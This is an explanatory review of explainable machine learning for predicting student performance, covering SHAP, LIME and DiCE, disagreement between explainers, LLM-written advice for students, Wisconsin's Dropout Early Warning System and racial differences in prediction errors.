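Showing that an explanation is false requires independent knowledge of what the model does, which is usually missing for a black box. One common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Swamy and colleagues (2023) consider such tests the most trustworthy available because they compare the explanation with the model rather than with people's expectations. But the tests ignore connections between features. If a model uses both logins and time online, removing logins may barely change the prediction because time online still carries most of the same information, so the test would make logins look unimportant even if they are important to the model.

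A better test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. In a 2024 study described by Hooshyar and colleagues, Hooshyar and Yang extracted rules from a neural network with built-in educational knowledge and turned them into a model. They then applied SHAP, LIME and other methods and compared the explanations with the rules. The explanations often failed to reflect how the model reached its decisions and frequently overstated the importance of less relevant features.

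A related paper, *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (2023), gives an example of such a rule, which predicts a high final score in computational thinking if a weighted sum of three learned quantities is above 4.64. Two of these represent the student's skills and grasp of concepts, and skills have the larger weight. The same paper found that three other models relied mostly on "small cheese consumption", a detail of students' play that has no obvious connection with computational thinking. This reliance was the models' main fault, and an untruthful explanation could have hidden it.

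Hooshyar and Yang's study is the most direct evidence that post-hoc methods misdescribe models of student performance. But it covers only one educational game and doesn't report how often the explanations were wrong or by how much. Some of the mismatch may also arise because rule weights and SHAP values measure different things. A rule can give skills a large weight, but SHAP should still give them a value near zero for a student whose skills are average.

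A vendor could also deliberately build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what it relies on, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. A college therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's SHAP chart as proof that a secret model ignores, say, race or disability. This finding doesn't show how often the two methods are wrong about an honestly built model.

### Whether agreement is reassuring

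A college might trust only the features that several explainers agree on, in case one is wrong. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, tried this in a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. They had 244 student records from four semesters, each listing 42 assessment scores in chronological order. A neural network trained on the first three semesters predicted which students would finish the fourth with a grade below C. After 24 assessments, it correctly flagged 19 of the 24 students who finished below C and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

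The team explained the predictions with DiCE and with Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, as each new score arrived. The two methods' rankings of the assessments agreed less and less as the semester went on. By the end, almost no assessment had the same position in both rankings. Their rank correlation had fallen to about 0.2, so they put roughly 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

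Exact matches decline partly because longer rankings match less often by chance. Two random rankings of any length have one item in the same position on average, so the expected agreement is 20% for five assessments and only 2.4% for 42. The rank correlation doesn't have this problem and also fell, so the growing disagreement is real. The two methods also measure different things. Gradient SHAP divides up the predicted probability, while DiCE's score is the share of its counterfactuals in which an assessment changes. Moving the threshold for a flag would change DiCE's scores but not Gradient SHAP's.

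Lu and colleagues report that each method's own ranking became more stable as scores came in, but some of the evidence for this is weak. After 20 assessments, about half of them were among the 20 that the same method ranked highest at the end of the semester, but choosing 20 of the 42 at random would give nearly the same share, 48%. The rank correlations with the final ranking were more convincing, at about 0.4 for Gradient SHAP and 0.6 for DiCE.

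Both methods ranked homeworks 1 to 4 and 6 among the most influential assessments. All 14 homeworks counted equally towards the final grade, so the rankings didn't just reproduce the grading scheme. Lu's team treats this overlap as a reason for more confidence, but not as proof that early homework causes students to pass. To help an individual student, they suggest that an instructor start with the assessments that both methods select. If the methods have no assessments in common, the instructor chooses between the two explanations.

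Choosing an assessment that both methods list is a sensible way to pick a topic for a conversation, but one shared assessment is little evidence that the explanations describe the model truthfully. Two random lists of five from the 42 assessments will share at least one about half the time. Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods are closely related. For example, the gradient multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients can give identical answers because their formulas coincide, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

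*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train the model so that different explainers agree more about it. The user chooses how much weight to put on agreement during training. This could spare staff from conflicting explanations, but an analyst would still have to check that the shared explanation was true. Leaving the conflicts in place may be worse, since data scientists have no established way to resolve them. When Krishna's team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

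### Whether readable models escape the problem

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation matches the model's calculations. But the weights can change a lot when the analyst refits the model, and people can misread them.

Instability usually comes from correlated features. Suppose that nearly every student at a college misses about as many assignments as classes. One model adds 3 percentage points of risk per absence and 1 per missed assignment, and another adds 1 per absence and 3 per missed assignment. For a student with five of each, both models add 20 points. The two models would fit the college's records almost equally well, so changing a few students in the training data could change which one the college gets. A counsellor using the first model would correctly learn that absences added 15 points to the student's risk, while a counsellor using the second would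 correctly learn that missed assignments did.

The choice between the two models affects unusual students. Someone with ten absences who submits every assignment gets 30 extra points from the first model and 10 from the second. The weights matter most for the kind of student the data contained the least information about.

Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

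Here R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. If they predict 80% of the variation in absences, the VIF is 5, and the standard error of the weight for absences is √5, or about 2.2, times what it would be if the features were unrelated. A weight of 3 with a standard error of 0.8 has a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 4.6. With a VIF of 5, the range widens to about −0.5 to 6.5, so the analyst can't be sure the weight is positive.

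In the data-structures course, most of the 42 assessments had a variance inflation factor (VIF) below 5, and five had a VIF between 5 and 6. Lu and colleagues consider this collinearity moderate. They also point out that the usual cut-offs come from regression, so a low VIF doesn't guarantee that SHAP or DiCE will handle correlated features well.

Short models still have this problem, but it is harder to see. A penalty for size tends to make the software keep absences and drop missed assignments, or the reverse, because the second feature adds little once the first is in the model. A counsellor who sees only absences in the model can't conclude that missed assignments don't matter. Small trees have a similar weakness, since a slight change in the data can replace the first question with another that separates students almost as well.

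The type of model can affect which factors appear important. In the comparison of Estonian pupils' maths results, Hooshyar and colleagues reported that decision trees, rule-based models and random forests mainly highlighted cognitive and motivational factors. Logistic regression, Bayesian networks and neural networks put more emphasis on cognitive factors, prior knowledge and demographic variables. A school might therefore have discussed motivation with a pupil if it had fitted a tree, but gaps in knowledge if it had fitted a logistic regression to the same records. Both types of model are usually readable, but reading one wouldn't have revealed that the other highlighted different factors.

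Weights also need careful interpretation because their size depends on the units. In Omar's model, a failed course has five times the weight of an absence, but his ten absences add twice as much to his predicted risk as his one failed course. Readable models therefore can't be used to establish which feature is "most important" any more than SHAP can. Their advantage is that staff can see the whole formula and use it to answer their own questions, including how Omar's predicted risk would change if he missed fewer classes.

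Post-hoc explanations reflect the model's instability and can add errors of their own. If a college retrains a neural network every year, correlated features can lead the new network to rely on different inputs, and even a perfectly accurate explainer will show the change. InterpretCC has the same weakness, because its gate might select absences after one round of training and missed assignments after the next.

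One remedy is to explain correlated features together. In the example of absences and missed assignments, the separate weights are unstable, but missing one more class and one more assignment adds 4 points in both models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that attributions to individual features can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can represent them. A counsellor may also find it more natural to discuss "missed classes and assignments" together than either feature alone.

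An analyst can check whether one weight is reliably larger than another by drawing 100 random samples of past students, with some students appearing more than once, and refitting the model to each. If absences outweigh missed assignments in 95 of the 100 models, the counsellor can reasonably start with absences, but if they do so in only 55, she should ask about both.

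## What counsellors, teachers and students do with explanations

A counsellor preparing to meet a flagged student needs to know why the system flagged her, whether the flag is credible and what could help. A faithful explanation of the model gives the reasons for the flag. It can also help the counsellor judge whether the flag is credible. For example, if the flag depends on 12 absences, the student may be able to show that the record is wrong. The explanation can't show what would help, because the model learned which past students failed, not what would have prevented their failure.

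### What advisers ask about risk scores

College advisers raised all of these questions in interviews with researchers at Columbia University. In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising*, Klempin, Grant and Ramos (2018) analysed the views of 58 staff at nine public colleges that were considering, planning or using risk scores. Twenty-six of them were advisers, teachers or others expected to work with the scores. Fourteen people were purely positive, 21 were purely critical, and 23 saw both benefits and problems. The main benefit, mentioned by 32 people, was directing support to the students who needed it.

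Seventeen people doubted the predictions themselves. One adviser said the system rated a student with a 3.9 grade average as high risk and a student with a 2.1, who couldn't pass a class in his major, as low risk. The adviser concluded that the ratings didn't matter. But the first rating may have been right, for instance if the student was behind on her tuition payments. An explanation or a model he could read would have let the adviser check.

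Another adviser could already see students' risk factors on a dashboard and asked, "So how do you address that risk factor?" Fifteen people complained about a lack of training, and eight said they didn't understand how the software calculated its predictions. A more faithful list of risk factors would have helped those eight, but it wouldn't have told the adviser how to address them.

Explanations also cannot resolve some doubts about a model's credibility. A staff member at a community college worried that the vendor's model treated everyone who left after a year as a failure, although some had transferred to a university. An explanation could correctly list the features behind such a student's score without showing that the model was predicting the wrong outcome.

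The interviews covered advising technology in general, and the analysis left out anyone without a clear opinion, so the counts don't show how common these views are among advisers. Klempin and colleagues also found that advisers and other users were more critical than administrators, and that staff at colleges already using the scores raised more concerns than staff at colleges still preparing to use them. Using the tools may have caused some of this scepticism, but the colleges could also have differed in other ways.

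### Predictors and causes

Suppose a college predicts who will fail a course from a single feature, whether a student regularly logs in to the course website. Students with long working hours have little time to study, so they log in less and fail more often. The college doesn't know anyone's working hours. Last year's 1,000 students were divided as follows:

| Logins | Working hours | Students | Failed | Failure rate |
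|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Long | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Rare | Short | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Regular | Long | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Regular | Short | 810 | 81 | 10% |

Of the 100 students who rarely logged in, 50 failed, compared with 135 of the other 900. The model therefore gives a student who rarely logs in a 50% risk and everyone else a 15% risk. A faithful explanation would be that rarely logging in adds 35 percentage points to the predicted risk.

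If the college made this year's students log in every day, the model would predict only 15 failures among the 100 who would otherwise have stayed away. But about 50 would still fail, because 80 of them would still be working long hours. A grant that let those 80 work less could reduce failures among the 100 to about 10 even if none of them logged in more often, though the model would still give them a 50% risk.

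Replacing a black box with a readable model wouldn't solve this problem, which arises even with a one-feature model that anyone can read. The missed logins still give a counsellor a reason to call the student and ask what is going on.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts*, also complain that published studies identify predictors without showing how to act on them. Knowing that forum visits or quiz attempts go along with good grades doesn't tell a teacher how to intervene. Personality traits such as conscientiousness predict performance too, but a counsellor can do little about them in a term. *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a tutorial on explaining single predictions, similarly notes that research mostly identifies the factors behind an outcome without offering advice.

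Cohausz argues in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* that explanations of a model are a good place to start looking for causes, but the rest of the work requires social science. In one of her examples, a student named Bob has a high predicted risk of dropping a course. He is taking three other courses at the same time. Two of them cover related material, which helps him, but all three add to his workload, which hurts him more. LIME or SHAP would probably show all three courses counting against him. A counterfactual search might find that dropping one of the related courses would be enough to change the prediction. Bob would do better to drop the unrelated course, which would reduce his workload without taking away any useful knowledge. Working this out from the explanation requires knowing what the courses teach.

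Cohausz suggests the following procedure:

1. Use LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter for students with a high predicted risk.
2. Search for the smallest change that would reverse each prediction, trying single features first, then pairs and so on.
3. Read social-science research on how those features affect dropout, and ask people who know the courses.
4. Draw a diagram of the likely causes, including ones the college can't observe directly, such as workload.
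5. Fit a regression based on the diagram and check whether the effects go in the expected directions.

Cohausz tried this on 10,000 invented students with 26 yes-or-no features, eight of which had no effect on dropout. Among the 318 students predicted to drop out, LIME selected one of the eight irrelevant features at least once, while SHAP selected seven. LIME missed two features that mattered only in combination, but the final regression recovered them. Cohausz acknowledges that this barely tests the causal steps, because she designed the data and already knew the causes.

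With real students, a regression on the same records can't establish causes. At the college with the login model, it would confirm that rare logins are associated with failure, but only someone who already suspected long working hours would think to ask about them. The search can also miss causes that don't vary between students. If every student gets the same confusing lectures, the lectures can't help predict who will fail, although improving them might help everyone.

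Explanations can still lead to sensible advice when the features are study activities. Cohausz describes a program by Mu and colleagues for students who get stuck in tutoring software. It recommended changing whichever feature SHAP ranked highest, and its recommendations generally matched what experts would have prescribed. It is less certain that following them would have helped. For example, a program might tell a student to review earlier material because students who know it do better, when those students do better because they had already covered both that material and the current topic in a previous course.

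### Whether teachers notice a false explanation

A counsellor or teacher who knows the students might be expected to spot an explanation that is wrong. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, tested this with 26 university teachers of science and technical subjects, five of them in pilot interviews. The other 21 each considered two courses. They first chose the features that they thought best separated passing from failing students. Then they saw three charts of what had mattered to a neural network, without knowing which method had produced each one. Two came from LIME and SHAP. The researchers had made the third one misleading by switching some features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The teachers chose the chart they trusted most:

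| Course | SHAP | LIME | False chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers picked the false chart 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 expected by chance. They were judging averages for a whole course, and some asked for more detail and for background on the students, so a teacher looking at one familiar student might do better. But these teachers were experienced and had technical training, and most counsellors would probably find the charts harder.

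Swamy and colleagues think that the teachers trusted whichever chart fitted their existing beliefs, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The features that teachers had chosen beforehand agreed with their favourite chart in only 26% of cases, and that figure means little without the equivalent figure for the charts they rejected. The team also points out that only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses. That is unsurprising, because the teachers didn't know which method was which and the charts for the two courses looked different.

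Eighteen of the 21 teachers came up with at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading the quizzes more evenly over the term. Explanations can evidently give teachers ideas, but this doesn't show that the explanations were right, because a false chart can give teachers ideas too.

In the case study *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*, Duan, Bo and colleagues predicted final exam scores in a computing course with 131 students and showed the instructor SHAP values for four models. In three of them, higher marks on the course's nine exercise assignments lowered the predicted exam score. In the linear regression, for example, top marks on the exercises took 1.4 points off one student's predicted score, while lower marks added 2.2 points to another's. The instructor couldn't believe that doing well on the exercises made students do worse in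 the exam.

The instructor had mistaken a predictor for a cause, which is easy to do with any list of features that "lower" a score. The models already included two earlier exams, so a negative SHAP value for high exercise marks could mean that, among students with equal scores on those exams, the ones with higher exercise marks did slightly worse in the final. Perhaps they had needed more practice to reach the same level.

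The team and the instructor replaced exercise marks and exercise time with marks per minute. Every feature now raised the predicted score, and the instructor found the predictions more trustworthy. The linear regression's typical error fell from 12.2 to 11.9 points and the random forest's from 12.5 to 11.8. With only about 39 students in the test set, such small improvements could be due to chance, but the model now clearly matched the instructor's expectations. His knowledge of the course may have led to a better feature, but revising features this way could also remove a surprising finding that was true.

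The team could have found the problem without SHAP, at least in the linear regression, which was the most accurate of the four original models. The instructor could have seen from its formula that exercise marks had a negative weight.

Some dashboards let advisers change a student's features and see how the prediction changes. In a test of two dashboards for advising future university students, 13 participants used such a simulation alongside an explanation of a black-box model's prediction. Using both helped them compare the model with their own ideas of what makes students succeed, and influenced how much they trusted the prediction.

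With a simulation, users can test the model's behaviour directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended, instead of interpreting a SHAP value. However, simulations may also make users more tempted to confuse predictors with causes. At the college with the login model, an adviser who changed a student's logins from "rare" to "regular" in the simulation would see the predicted risk fall from 50% to 15%, and might well tell the student to log in more.

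### Whether readable models improve judgement

Rudin expects people to make better use of a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this idea in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and in whether participants could see the formula.

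As expected, participants who saw the formula of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These results count against the claim that readable models automatically lead to better decisions. A counsellor busy adding up points might overlook that a student's 60 absences include a term abroad. But the experiments don't favour post-hoc explanations either, because participants who couldn't see the formula saw only the inputs and the prediction, without LIME or SHAP output. The participants also knew nothing about the apartments beyond what was on the screen, whereas a counsellor can ask the student.

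Very few studies in education directly compare interpretable models with post-hoc explanations. In one study, 56 teachers rated InterpretCC, an intrinsically interpretable model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* describes this as the first known study of how people perceive such models, but it did not include a small decision tree or SHAP. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment comparing the decisions of counsellors given a readable model with those of counsellors given an equally accurate black box with explanations.

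Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give 60 counsellors the records of 20 past students, with an attendance error planted in five of the records. They could then measure how many errors each group caught and how well it predicted the students' outcomes, and record what advice each counsellor would have given. Without results like these, the claim that either approach improves counselling is mostly an assumption.

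### Students who receive explanations

Students seem to like explanations. Cohausz describes a study by Conati and colleagues in which students generally trusted a tutoring program's hints more, and found them more useful, when the program explained them. The benefit may depend on the student's personal characteristics.

Explanations that students like do not necessarily help them learn more. In *Using machine learning explainability methods to personalize interventions for students*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2022) used model explanations to adapt learning software to each student. They compared it with a version that followed rules written by experts, such as how long students had spent on each topic and the expected order of the topics. According to a later summary by Swamy's group, the explanations took a lot of work to integrate and brought only limited learning gains compared with the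 experts' feedback.

That summary comes from Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, who used language models to turn explanations into advice for students. Their system works in four steps:

1. A neural network predicts from the first five weeks of an online course whether a student will pass.
2. LIME or one of two counterfactual methods identifies the important features.
3. A language model selects what to tell the student, following a theory from social science. One theory, for example, favours causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control.
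4. The language model writes a short message about the goal, how the student is doing and what to do next.

The team recruited 114 university students online and told them that the explanations were about their own performance in three courses. Each time, students saw the original explanation and three written by the language model, all with graphs, and chose their favourite. They preferred one of the language model's versions 89.5% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they had chosen at random. They also rated the original explanations lower for usefulness, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.2 for one of the rewritten versions.

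Students then chose what to do in the following week, most often studying more regularly, followed by attempting more problems. To estimate the benefit, Swamy and colleagues increased the corresponding features in the data and reran a neural network. Average predicted performance improved by 14% to 21%, depending on the explanation method. No student had changed anything, so these figures measure only the change in the network's predictions. If the college made everyone log in, the login model would predict an even bigger improvement, although just as many students would fail.

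### What fluent wording adds and hides

A language model can turn "regularity, week 4: −0.31" into a suggestion to study on the same days each week. For most students and many counsellors, this is an improvement. The model can also leave out features that the student can't change and mention upcoming material.

But the message can't be more accurate than the explanation it is based on. LIME and the counterfactual methods often give different explanations for the same student, and a language model can write an equally convincing message from either one. The student would see only one set of confident advice and couldn't tell that another method would have led to different advice.

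The language model can also add reasons that don't come from the explanation method. For seven of iLLuMinaTE's eight sets of instructions, more than 90% of the reports written in the third step relied only on the method's results. For the eighth, only 45% did when the method was LIME. GPT-4o, which had also written some of the reports, did most of this checking, after its answers matched those of human experts about 95% of the time on a sample.

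In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (August 2026), Pan, Meng and Suk apply a stricter check to a small language model. They started with a black box that estimates how much advanced maths courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. This task is closer to what a counsellor needs than predicting dropout, because it concerns the effect of something the student could do. The estimates are only right if the data include every important difference between students who took advanced maths and similar students who didn't.

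The team broke each estimate down into a sum. For one student, it was:

| Part of the estimate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average effect for all students | +22.9 |
| Attends a private school | −4.6 |
| High maths score | −4.1 |
| Below-average family income and status | +3.8 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +3.1 |
| Combination of maths score and school climate | −1.6 |
| Everything else | +2.0 |
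| Estimated effect | +21.5 |

Including the last line before the total is honest, because it shows the reader the 2 points that the named features leave unexplained. SHAP would have divided those points among the named features.

A larger language model turned about 7,300 of these sums into paragraphs, and the small model learned to produce the estimate, the sum and the paragraph from a student's record alone. The small model runs on a laptop in about ten seconds, so student records don't have to leave the school.

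For 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the paragraphs passed an audit, which checked that the sums added up and that every number in the text matched the sum. But the small model had written those sums itself, so a paragraph could pass even if its estimate was far from the black box's. The correlation between the two models' estimates was only 0.71, and the small model's estimates were usually too close to the average.

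This mattered most for students with unusual results. The black box advised 34 of the 1,834 students against advanced maths, but the small model recommended it to all 34. The small model still agreed with the black box on 98.1% of recommendations, the same rate as a rule that recommended advanced maths to everyone. A counsellor meeting one of the 34 would read a clear, personal paragraph whose numbers added up, with no sign of a problem.

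The black box may have been wrong about some of the 34, since nobody can observe how the same student would have done both with and without the course. Pan and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. In the version where 97% of people benefited and the black box had to estimate the effects from data, the small model recommended the treatment to everyone whom the treatment would clearly harm. Most of these errors came from the black box, which had already recommended the treatment to 93% of those people. About a quarter of the factors that the small model cited had no influence on the true effect, but 99.8% of its paragraphs passed the audit for matching numbers.

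The wording can also mislead parents. The paragraph for the student in the table says that attending a private school "lowers the benefit" of advanced maths. A parent could easily conclude that changing schools would raise that benefit, but Pan and colleagues caution that the sums describe statistical associations in the fitted model. Most parents would be less likely to draw this causal conclusion from a row in a table than from a sentence about their own child.

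A school could reduce these risks by showing the black box's estimate next to the paragraph and having a counsellor review every student for whom the two recommendations differ (34 students in this test). But the school would then have to keep the black box running, which the small model was supposed to make unnecessary.

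## Whether risk predictions help students

A risk prediction helps a student only if someone acts on it and the action works. Some researchers therefore think the choice of model matters less than the help a school gives after the model flags a student. If the school's tutoring doesn't work, the school gains little by replacing a black box with a model its counsellors can understand. But a counsellor who knows why the model flagged a student might choose better help, so the type of model could still matter.

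### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. High-school counsellors used the results mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes the models as combinations of methods such as random forests and boosted trees. The models used over 40 features, including test scores, race, gender, family income and school size. Every year, the department fitted new models to the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew, so the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

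The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how a score between 0 and 100 became a label. Each score had a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students, and the department compared the resulting range with a threshold of 78.5:

- High risk (red): the whole range is below 78.5, as with a score of 74.
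- Moderate risk (yellow): the range includes 78.5, as with a score of 77.
- Low risk (green): the whole range is above 78.5, as with a score of 85.

About 11% of students got a red label and 6% a yellow one.

The dashboard also rated each student's attendance, behaviour, school moves and test results. Most of these ratings followed simple rules. For example, missing more than 20 days of school led to a high-risk rating for attendance, and changing schools more than once led to a high-risk rating for mobility. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction suggested that a school could respond to a high-risk student's low attendance with a programme to improve it.

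These ratings were readable, but they didn't explain the score, because they came from separate cut-offs and the model also used race, income and the student's school. A student with good attendance, no suspensions and no moves could in principle still get a red label, and the dashboard would not have shown her counsellor why.

### Accurate ranking, uncertain benefit

Perdomo's team had nearly a decade of data, including eighth-grade risk scores and graduation outcomes for about 215,000 students. The scores ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but underestimated their chances of graduating. Nearly 97% of students with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a yellow label and just under 70% of those with a red one.

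To test whether the labels helped, the team used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Two students whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point are nearly alike, but one may be labelled red and the other yellow. If those just on the red side graduate more often, the label is the likely reason. The team compared students within one point of each cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

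| Change of label | Students compared | Effect on graduating on time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the range also includes no effect and a small harm, so the result does not establish whether the system helps students.

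The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off, who were the least at risk of those with red labels. Students with much lower scores may have gained more from the label, or less. The estimate combines any benefit of extra help with any harm from being called high risk, so a small average effect could result from larger benefits and harms that partly cancel out.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to effectively help students who were labelled red. That is plausible, but they didn't observe what counsellors did.

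### Predicting from the school alone

The team then asked whether the state needed individual predictions at all. They trained two boosted-tree models on about 160,000 students and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used every feature. The other used only facts about students' schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local income, so it gave everyone in the same environment the same score.

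Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated lowest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those whom the school-and-district model rated lowest. The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts. In a year group of 65,000, each model would flag 7,150 students. About 2,790 of those flagged by the full model would not graduate on time, compared with about 2,290 of those flagged by the other model.

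Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for graduation rates. If help raises any flagged student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces about 360 extra graduates whichever model chooses the students. This assumes that help works equally well for everyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. If help instead rescued one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail, choosing students with the full model would produce about 350 extra graduates, compared with about 285 for the school-and-district model. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how the benefit varies with risk.

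The simpler approach also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model, but the school-and-district model didn't flag them. Perdomo's team replies that these students' schools have fewer at-risk students and more staff time for each.

Directing money to schools also allows help that no counsellor can give one student at a time, such as smaller classes, and is easy to justify in public. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to higher graduation rates is finding help that works, rather than finding the students who need it. They warn against applying their results to places unlike Wisconsin, whose poor and affluent students largely attend school in different districts.

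### What a red label meant

In April 2023 the news organisation The Markup published an investigation of the system, summarised in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Two Black students its reporter had interviewed later gave their own account in The Markup. Their article, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

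The three-quarters figure must refer to warnings that a student would not graduate, because nearly all the students with green labels did graduate. It is close to Perdomo's figure of just under 70%. Wisconsin's threshold, like Montana's low thresholds, makes many false alarms almost inevitable, because even a student with a 75% chance of graduating gets a red label.

Whether the label is "wrong" therefore depends on how staff read it. Red students are about ten times as likely as green students not to graduate on time, but a colour next to a name doesn't convey that, and a teacher who takes red to mean "will drop out" will be mistaken about most of them. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that the investigation showed staff had no proper training in what the labels meant or how to respond. Some students called the labels stigmatising.

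One of the two students, Mia Townsend, described a counsellor who wouldn't recommend advanced courses because her grades had been uneven. She took two anyway and enjoyed them. She didn't connect this advice to the early warning system. The counsellor seems to have relied on grades that anyone could read, so a reason that is easy to understand can also discourage a student.

On 12 October 2023 the state removed the scores from its dashboards. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it was pausing both this system and a similar one for college readiness while it explored tools that would better meet schools' needs. The letter didn't mention race or the investigation. On its web page for the dashboards, the department describes the systems' future as under evaluation.

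On-time graduation in Wisconsin reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is weak evidence of the effect of dropping the system, because that class had started high school two years before the scores were discontinued.

### Errors that differ by race

The Markup reported more wrong predictions for Black and Hispanic students, while Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to the true graduation rates for non-White students than for White students. Both findings can be right because there are several ways to measure error.

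In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that each student has either a 40% or a 5% risk of dropping out, and these risks are exactly right. The school flags every student with a 40% risk. Group A has more students with serious problems than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged students who drop out | 160 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
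| Future graduates whom the model flags | 240 of 810 (30%) | 60 of 915 (7%) |
| Future dropouts whom the model misses | 30 of 190 (16%) | 45 of 85 (53%) |

Flagged students in both groups are equally likely to drop out, but future graduates in group A are over four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The model is also more likely to miss future dropouts in group B. This tradeoff applies whether or not the model is interpretable.

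Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, found the same pattern in a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They used 27 common features to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree after enrolling at a four-year college. These were the errors of their random forest:

| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | 6% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
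| Didn't earn a degree, but the model predicted success | 73% | 65% | 33% | 28% |

If a college used these predictions for admission, the errors in the first row would exclude Black and Hispanic students who would have succeeded. If it used them to offer tutoring, the errors in the second row would deprive many White and Asian students of help. Logistic regression and decision trees were also biased against Black and Hispanic students, and all the models had similar accuracy. Gándara's team tried four techniques for reducing the bias. Adding a fairness requirement to training was the most effective, but none of the techniques removed the differences.

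Another way to look for bias is to check whether students with the same score have the same actual risk. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) did this for Virginia's community colleges with two logistic regressions, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. Neither used race. Both underestimated the risk of Black students near the cut-off, so a college that used them to offer support would help too few of those students.

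In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), colleges flag the 30% of students with the lowest predicted chance of completing a course. Of those flagged, 53.8% of White students would complete the course anyway, compared with 47.2% of Black students. Some White students would therefore get help ahead of Black students who needed it more.

The Wisconsin scores had the same flaw. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students about 60. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

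### What a readable model shows about race

The two Wisconsin students were shocked to learn that the system used race. The state's web page mentioned only "student demographic attributes". A full list of features would have revealed the use of race, even if the model was a black box. An interpretable model would also have shown how much race affected the predictions.

A model's weight on race doesn't show whether the model treats a group badly. When Bird and her co-authors added race to the model for course completion, being Black had a weight of −0.3, which multiplies the odds of completing by 0.74. This lowers a prediction of 60% to 53%. Adding race reduced the bias, because it moved more Black students onto the list for support, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. Many people would still call the weight discrimination if they saw it. If a college used the same model for admission,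 the weight would count against Black applicants.

In the model for degree completion, the weight was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and adding race made the bias slightly worse. The two models used similar data and came from the same team, so a college can't assume that a remedy that worked for another model will work for its own. It has to compare its model's predictions with what happened to students in each group.

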